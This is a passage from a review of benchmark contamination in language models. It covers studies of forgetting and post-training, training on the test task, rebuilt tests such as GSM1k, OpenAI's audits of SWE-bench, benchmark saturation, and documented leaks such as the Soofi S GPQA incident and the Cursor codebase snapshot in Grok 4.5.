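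Forgetting is less reassuring for current models because developers tend to add benchmark-style data late in training. From the settings of published training runs, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10%. Olmo 3's TinyMATH, for example, came in mid-training, and the ZebraLogic copies came in the reinforcement learning after that, so the model had little further training in which to forget them.

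### Contamination after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Later training can bring back the effect of contamination on test scores even after it seems to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' scores jumped, then fell to about the level of the clean versions.

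They then trained both copies on the benchmarks' official training splits, which contained no test items. Some runs used ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, and others used reinforcement learning with a program that rewarded good answers. In nearly every case, the contaminated model scored more than 2 points higher than the other copy on the contaminated benchmark, and in one case about 4 points higher.

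A developer who checked for contamination only at the end of pretraining would have found nothing. However, each of these gaps is close to the margin of error. For two models with middling scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test items, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 3 to 4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gap reappears across models and benchmarks.

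After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, or on HumanEval, but after reinforcement learning they had a small advantage on both. On the mathematics tests, larger models had a larger GSM8K-specific advantage after fine-tuning but a smaller one after reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into more general skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because remembering a GSM8K problem may help a model solve an altered version.

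Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a contaminated model worse at predicting the test solutions. They fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training split and measured how well the models predicted the test solutions before and after. Prediction improved for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, stayed the same at 10 and got worse above that. When the numbers in the problems were changed, prediction improved in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were apparently learning some mathematics while losing the solutions they had memorised. A fall in a test score after fine-tuning may therefore be a sign of earlier contamination, although it could also mean that fine-tuning damaged the model.

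These findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained models on a small amount of test data, let its effect fade, and compared these models with clean ones after the same fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after fine-tuning, and their most contaminated models had memorised a great deal of text that they could then forget.

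### Shared style without shared items

A fine-tuned model can gain an unfair advantage without training on any version of a test item. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, then tested the models' mathematics on 250 GSM8K problems translated into Greek by people and 1,095 others translated by a language model. The translating model came from the same commercial family as the models that wrote most of the Greek reasoning in the training data.

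The next table gives accuracy for the original Qwen model and three fine-tuned versions of it, which trained on different selections of the data.

| Model | Human translations | Machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 90.7 | −4.9 |
| Fine-tuned on part of the reasoning data | 94.0 | 95.1 | +1.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all the reasoning data | 93.6 | 95.3 | +1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning, then on general data as well | 87.6 | 90.4 | +2.8 |

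The original model scores highest on the human translations, but two of the three fine-tuned versions beat it by more than 4 points on the machine translations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the fine-tuned models had adapted to the machine translator's style of Greek. The two sets contain different problems, but if the machine-translated ones were simply harder, the fine-tuned models should have lost accuracy on them too.

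A search found no runs of 13 words shared between the mathematics problems and the training data. Such a search can miss paraphrases, so it doesn't prove that the problems were new to the models. If shared style is the cause, the human translations revealed it at little cost, whereas a search for duplicates could not, because there would be none to find.

The same study had ordinary contamination in its logic test. The test and part of the training data came from the same dataset, and 175 of the 450 test items shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing those items changed the models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so the contamination had also distorted comparisons between the models.

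Kirouane and Petrocheilos also measured how much chance affects such experiments. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. This is larger than many of the contamination effects above, though it comes from one model and one test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so the large jumps in their results are more trustworthy than the small differences between neighbouring doses.

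### Training on every common task

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to treating gains on held-out items as a distortion. Developers may want to cover every common task in training, so that users seldom ask for anything unfamiliar, rather than build a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks. If the resulting models are useful, their shallow generalization may not matter.

The researchers accept this as a valid aim, but say that developers who pursue it should state openly that they have departed from the usual assumption that training and test data are separate. They add that a model that perfectly fills the gaps between its training examples may still not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle new kinds of task.

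The objection is strongest for benchmarks whose tasks people want done. Many users want short Python functions, and training on MBPP duplicates improved results on a second set of Python tasks. Few users need a model to choose between two suspects in a murder mystery, so a MuSR score is useful mainly as a sign of how well a model reasons about other things. A model that gains 20 points by practising mysteries may be no better at reasoning about anything else.

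## Evidence from released models and public benchmarks

The experiments above measure contamination by comparing a model with a clean copy of itself. Outsiders have no clean copy of a released model, and few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to make one. Researchers instead compare newer models with older ones, scores on an old test with scores on a newly written one, or scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones. These comparisons include the models people use, but contamination is never the only difference between the two sides.

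### Newer and older models at equal computing power

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the newest from June 2024. They used only models whose developers had stated the number of training tokens, so that they could estimate the compute used in pretraining. They divided the models into those released before and after November 2023. Around then, technical reports began to mention practices that could prepare a model for benchmarks. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures partly by benchmark results.

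The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computing power. Below the threshold c, a model does no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of C, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

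They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some that had scored near chance improved by more than ten points. The gap between the two groups shrank to half a point on both tests, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

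The next table adds five harder benchmarks. The researchers reused the fine-tuned models for these without adapting the training data to the new tests.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models before fine-tuning | Size of the gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
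| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap remained statistically significant only on the last two. On MMLU-Pro, it probably remained partly because the benchmark's questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

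The makers of a well-known public leaderboard chose GPQA and MuSR partly because they believed current models were not contaminated with them. GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was new. Newer models led on both benchmarks anyway, but the lead disappeared once every model had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

### Memorised answers as an explanation

Newer models could also have led because their training data contained more test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have two experiments that count against this.

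One experiment used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the practice data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than those between newer and older models, so practice alone can produce a gap of the observed size. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

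The other experiment changed the format of the questions. Testers normally score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities a model gives each full answer as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. The researchers then listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, and asked for the letter. Newer models now led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by full answers instead of letters cut the newer models' lead there to 0.8 points.

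The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both, unless it had memorised only the answer letters. In that case, it would probably have kept some of its lead after all the models were trained on other questions, but newer models kept almost none. Newer models therefore led on MMLU mostly because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not because they had more knowledge.

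Developers can prepare a model for particular benchmarks without copying their examples. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, even the web documents ranked closest to benchmark examples had a similarity of only about 0.5, where identical texts would score 1. Training on these documents still changed which benchmarks a model did well on.

### Practice and real skill

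The closing of the gap could mean that newer models were no more capable than older ones, only better prepared for the tests, or that they had learned something useful in pretraining that fine-tuning then taught the older models too.

For MMLU, the change of format supports the first reading. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because the researchers did not run an equivalent format test and 600,000 problems are enough to teach a model a good deal of school mathematics. A user who wanted sums done correctly would have been right to prefer the newer models. A statistical analysis in the same study attributes 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K to training on the test task, and about zero to other improvements. However, the analysis counts anything the fine-tuning could supply as preparation, so it cannot separate rehearsal from skill.

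Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Fine-tuning at first lowered the scores of several models, mostly newer ones, until the researchers reduced the learning rate. They therefore repeated the MMLU analysis with the best of five learning rates for each newer model and the standard rate for older ones, and the gap was still only half a point. Moving the date that separates older from newer models by two months in either direction made little difference. The pattern also held for 36 models already trained to follow instructions, where fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

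Dividing the models by training language instead of date also produces a gap. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English. This lead also fell to about a point after the fine-tuning, so the original scores alone are not good evidence that bilingual training improves reasoning.

### Sudden gains and rankings

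Researchers use *emergence* for abilities that seem absent in small models and then appear quickly as models grow. MMLU was a standard example because models scored no better than guessing up to a certain amount of computing power, then improved sharply. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of practice questions and estimated this threshold, c, each time. The last column gives the share of the variation in MMLU accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of computing power.

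| Practice questions | Threshold (10²¹ arithmetic operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 0.56 | 95% |

Without practice, the threshold at which MMLU scores jump is about the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. With 64,000 practice questions, it is close to that of a Pythia model with 410 million. Much of the apparent jump was therefore an improvement in the ability to handle the test's format. An earlier explanation was that such jumps come from measuring accuracy, which gives no credit for being nearly right, but the MMLU jump remained when the researchers used a measure that gives partial credit. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered the threshold by a factor of 17.

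Fine-tuning also changed the models' rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the largest move was 16. The researchers also measured how far newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of computing power. Fine-tuning reduced this measure from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

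### Training every model before testing it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, testers should give every model the same large amount of it. They support this with an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

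Zhang and colleagues tested whether training each model for a benchmark before testing it, which they call *train-before-test*, makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. They took 61 models with at most 14 billion parameters and trained a separate version of each for each of 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on every benchmark before and after this training and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ.

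The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the fine-tuning and 88% of the time afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The average τ between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

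To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement by making all the models alike, the researchers ranked the original models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, these rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Since the text measurements involved no fine-tuning, the benchmark rankings must reflect something already in the models. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning raises benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

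After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks, up from 70% before. Models pretrained with more computing power tend to score higher on this factor. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of this shared variation may come from large models outscoring small ones on all the benchmarks. The factor is therefore probably less useful for choosing between two models of similar size.

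The procedure takes a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, after trying three learning rates for each. In the earlier study, fine-tuning 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, while testing them took about 400. Testers may be able to save some of that time by using fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree so much better. However, the researchers had excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the findings apply to benchmarks where fine-tuning works.

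### Potential and the model as shipped

Most people use a model as its developer released it. A company that wants to sort customer complaints next week needs to know how well the model does this now. It does not need to know that a rival model would do better after 50,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say their method compares models' potential, which matters to someone who plans to adapt a model. They recommend reporting it alongside ordinary scores. Many commercial developers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily, so the method is hard to apply to some of the models people most want to compare.

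The result can also depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Many reasoning benchmarks have no training split, so a tester has to choose one of these datasets, and another might have given a different result.

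One proposed method needs only a single labelled example. The model is first trained on that example with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the expected answer format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times. The most common answer to each question is treated as correct, and training reinforces the attempts that match it. Across three random choices of the labelled example, accuracy varied by less than a point.

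This amounts to training on test questions without their answers. To see whether the models were just fitting those questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of the test and found that they scored almost the same on both halves.

They then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and several versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After every model received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. However, one version, trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

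Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The 27-point lead is based on scores from different teams' papers, so some of it may reflect different testing conditions. The difficulty with GSM8K also applies here. Several of the improved versions had also received reinforcement learning on competition problems or similar training, so the original may have caught up by learning the same skill. The experiment shows that the skill was cheap to acquire, which is useful to know before paying for a specialised model.

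### Rebuilt tests

Researchers can also keep the models fixed and vary the test, by writing new items with the same procedure as the old ones and giving both sets to the same models. If a model scores 80% on the old items and 72% on new ones of equal difficulty, the 8-point difference came from something specific to the old items, most plausibly their presence in the training data.

Recht and colleagues made this method well known in 2019, when they built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. Models were less accurate on the new images but largely kept their ranking. A leak probably doesn't explain the loss, because almost every model shared it. The results on single-label scoring suggest that some of the loss may occur because more of the new images have several correct labels.

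Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the method to GSM8K. They paid people to write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took that many steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

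Scores dropped by up to about 8 points on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

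### Harder items or contamination

A drop of this kind proves nothing until researchers show that the new items aren't harder. In Zhang, Da and colleagues' study, 14 people who had not written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that the new problems were no harder, but with so few people, the check could have missed a 10% difference in either direction. The team also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. These models can't have seen GSM8K, but they are so weak that they would fail most problems in either set, so their similar scores are poor evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

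The comparison between models is more convincing. If the new GSM1k problems were harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost similar amounts, but some lost several points, others lost none, and the Claude models did slightly better on the new set. With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance can produce a 3-point difference for a single model, so only the larger drops, such as those of 8 points, are solid evidence.

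Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, and this relationship explained about 36% of the variation in the models' ranks. That points towards memorisation as the cause, although training on many imitations of GSM8K could also make its wording more predictable. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of them makes little difference.

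A rebuilt test can miss contamination that also helps with new items. In the MuSR experiments above, training on test items helped as much with unseen mysteries as with seen ones, so a new set from the same generator would have shown no drop. GSM1k therefore measures only the advantage tied to particular GSM8K problems.

Other researchers have since automated the rebuilding of benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues describe work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who turned benchmark problems into programs that produce new numbers for each test. Srivastava's team found large drops in scores on MATH, including for leading models. Programs are cheaper than writers, but they vary only the numbers, and the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder unless the programs control their size.

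GSM1k was useful only for a limited time. Its makers kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025. By mid-2024 the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for either set to distinguish between them.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software repairs, with tasks drawn from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and in August 2024 released the 500 they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models. The projects and their repairs are public, and many developers train models on them.

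OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a search for memorised solutions in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question them about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how many task-specific details each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

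All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report word for word, along with the official fix and its line numbers. This is hard to explain except by memorization. Given part of a bug report about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt had not mentioned.

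The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model reproduced a comment and several lines of code that the repair removed. Those lines were in the project's public code before the repair, so a model could have memorised them without being trained on the solution. A model attempting the task would also have access to them.

OpenAI does not say what share of the tasks each model had memorised, or estimate how much this raised their scores. The closest it comes is reporting that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The true effect could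 be larger if memory also helped on ordinary tasks, or smaller if some of the 31 were good guesses.

### Faulty tests

Those tasks were nearly impossible because their tests were faulty, which is a separate problem from contamination. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

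The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so faulty tests could explain much of the slowdown. Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has seen the official repair may have memorized an arbitrary function name that even a skilled programmer couldn't deduce from the bug report.

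OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The same search had also found memorised details from SWE-Bench Pro, but much less often, and no model had reproduced a whole repair. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

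By then, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers in the audit judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14.4 points, even if it passed every sound one. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lax, which makes a task easier to pass. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 5 points came from tasks with other faults, such as unstated requirements. Models may have guessed those requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. OpenAI's second audit can't show which, because it looked for faulty tasks and not for memorised solutions.

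### Public and private benchmarks

If contamination were the main reason models reach the top of public benchmarks, private benchmarks should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark *saturated* when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of the gap's random error, then convert the result into an index between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the scores are too close to tell the models apart.

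By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones had similar saturation values, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

Four benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, about the same share as among all 60, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks in general that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. The comparison could therefore miss a large difference between private and public benchmarks in either direction.

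To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index's random error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The index is 0.86 (high saturation) on a test with 400 items, but 0.47 (moderate) on a test with 10,000. Yet on the larger test, the 4-point gap is nearly nine times its ordinary standard error, so the test easily separates the two models. When the researchers used the actual number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the square-root adjustment.

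The study also found that larger tests were less saturated, but its formula always gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age was among the most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the factors.

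### How much contamination explains

Saturation and contamination are different, and even a large study of private benchmarks could not infer one from the other. Models can bunch together at the top of a private test because they have all mastered the task, or because their developers all trained on similar tasks, which hiding the test items does not prevent. The GPQA and MuSR results above are examples of how practice can raise scores on tests that the models have probably not seen. On a public test, contamination can raise or lower the index. The index rises if all the leading models have memorised the same items, but falls if only one has, because that model pulls ahead of the others.

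A saturated private benchmark shows that models can reach saturation without leaked test items. Measuring how much leaked items add to scores on a public benchmark requires testing the same models on matched public and private items, as Zhang, Da and colleagues did. The largest drop they found from public to private items was 8 points, less than half of the 19-point average lead that newer models had on GSM8K at equal computing power. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different sets of models, but it suggests that practice with this kind of problem contributed more to GSM8K scores than memory of particular problems did.

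The figures make the boundary between these two explanations look clearer than it is. A developer could call the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data ordinary practice, while an inspector could call them contamination. Neither rebuilding the test nor fine-tuning every model would resolve that disagreement.

How much memorization helps also varies with the benchmark. A strong model can solve a school mathematics problem without having seen it, so prior exposure adds little. This is consistent with the absence of a drop among the leading models on GSM1k. But when a software task's hidden tests require a name that the task doesn't state, skill alone can't reliably produce the answer, and a model that remembers the official repair can outscore one that is better at programming. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, and a growing share of the remaining differences between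 them depends on the faulty ones.

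## Documented cases of reuse and the safeguards that followed

Scores alone rarely show whether or how test items got into a model's training data. In a few cases, developers have published enough to answer both questions. Some had trained on test data by mistake, and others had done it on purpose and said so.

### The Soofi S incident

In July 2026 a consortium released Soofi S, a publicly funded German–English model, with a detailed inventory of its training data. The inventory listed QA-base, a dataset meant to contain paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks. Soon afterwards, outsiders who examined QA-base found that it also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German. The consortium confirmed this and documented the incident in version 3 of its report. The Decoder's *German AI consortium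 releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* covered that version on 24 July.

GPQA has no training split. All its questions are in a single split, which is labeled "train" by default on Hugging Face, the website where developers share most such datasets. The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name, so it took in the whole evaluation set when it should have skipped GPQA. That set includes GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers most often report scores on.

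The consortium then checked the source files of every dataset in QA-base and found the same fault in three more: TruthfulQA, BLiMP (which tests grammar) and the Inverse Scaling tasks (on which larger models tend to do worse). Each had been published only for evaluation, with a single split labelled "train" or "validation". The consortium doesn't report scores on these three, but it named them so that nobody who tests Soofi S on them mistakes the results for ability.

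The second training phase included about 330 million tokens from QA-base, repeated ten times. If QA-base contained one paraphrase of a GPQA question in each language, the model trained on that question's content about twenty times. This happened late in training, so the model had little time to forget it.

The consortium had tracked benchmark scores throughout this phase, and nothing looked wrong. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. Over the same period, the model gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval. Training on NVIDIA's benchmark-seeded questions had raised a GPQA score by about as much as the rise seen here, apparently without any test items, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a rise of this size comes from leaked questions or from training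 on similar ones.

The test is also too small to reveal a modest jump. The score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86. The 95% margin of error on each score is between 6 and 7 points, and the margin on the difference is about 9.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The whole rise is therefore only a little larger than chance could produce, and a sudden gain of five correct answers between two checkpoints would have looked like noise.

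Comparing Soofi S with a similar model would have given a better warning. It has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and at launch it led that model by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The Decoder's original article attributed the lead to the German data recipe. Yet Soofi S led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, and it was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. This discrepancy would not have been proof, because Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on a 500-problem mathematics test.

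The consortium withdrew its GPQA-Diamond scores in both languages, along with a group of "held-out" tests that had included GPQA, and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. The English average for Soofi S rose from 70.1 to 77.3 and the German one from 79.1 to 85.3, because the withdrawn tests were harder than the rest. The old and new averages are not comparable, but the order of the models stayed the same. Soofi S still leads the next fully open model by 1.5 points in English and 5.9 in German.

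Dropping GPQA removes the effect of that test only. Soofi S also trained on the training splits of other benchmarks through QA-base, and where those benchmarks count towards the averages, part of the lead may come from training on the test task. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on data it had withheld and says the results hold up. This is useful evidence about leaked items, although Ellamind has an interest in the outcome.

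Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions, because there is no version of the model trained without them to compare it with. The consortium corrected QA-base but did not announce a retrained model, so GPQA scores for Soofi S are still a poor measure of the model's ability.

### Reuse that developers declared

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, using labels from human annotators. They were worried about overfitting to the 7,500 problems in the MATH training split, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training. They scored their models only on the remaining 500, which they had chosen at random. Other developers later adopted those 500 problems as a benchmark called MATH-500.

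Because the MATH-500 problems were chosen at random, a model should score about the same on them as on the full test, apart from sampling error. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 1.1 on the full test, so two models that differ by 2 points on MATH-500 may well be equally good.

The researchers also published their step labels, which cover solutions to the 4,500 problems. A model trained on those labels can still be tested on MATH-500, but not on the full test set. Its MATH-500 score is also hard to compare with that of a model trained only on the original 7,500 problems, because it has trained on 60% more problems from the same source. Both scores are legitimate, but a table that lists them should include each model's training set.

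Translation researchers have long reused old tests as training data. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition with newly translated texts, and entrants commonly fine-tune their systems on earlier years' test sets. Those sets are small, but professional translators made them and their texts resemble the next test. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used the same kind of data to turn a general language model into a translator called ALMA. They fine-tuned it on the WMT test sets from 2017 to 2020 and the development and test sets of Flores-200, a multilingual translation benchmark, for a total of only 58,000 sentence pairs. They then tested ALMA on later WMT sets.

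ALMA's scores on the later sets are valid because the texts were new. But it can't be compared fairly with other models on Flores-200, which other researchers still use as a test, or on the four older WMT sets. The yearly competition avoids this problem because all entrants switch to the same new test. Still, an entrant that leaves the old sets out of training will probably do worse on the new one than an equally capable entrant that trains on them.

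TruthfulQA was designed to test models that had seen none of its 817 questions, even as examples in a prompt. Researchers have since trained on part of it and tested on the rest. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues used labelled answers from one half to find patterns in a model's activations associated with true statements. They strengthened those patterns while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves. The method raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' transfer experiments, described earlier, also trained on some TruthfulQA questions and tested on others.

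Such a split keeps the test questions out of training, so it supports comparing a method with its own baseline, but not with models that were tested as the benchmark's makers intended. The questions share a purpose and a style, so a model trained on 400 of them may have learned to reject any answer that sounds like folk wisdom. That would raise its score on the other half without making it more truthful about a subject such as tax law.

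Contamination can also occur when two laboratories split the same benchmark differently. If each picks a random half for training, about half of the second laboratory's test questions will be in the first one's training data. If the first laboratory's model is 90% accurate on questions it has seen and 60% accurate on others, it would gain 15 points on the second laboratory's test, by the contamination formula given earlier. Publishing a list of the questions in each part prevents this if later users follow the list.

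### Cursor's own code in Grok 4.5

On 8 July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring the coding company Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor, which runs the coding-agent benchmark CursorBench, trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally got into the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear", left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, and said it had removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

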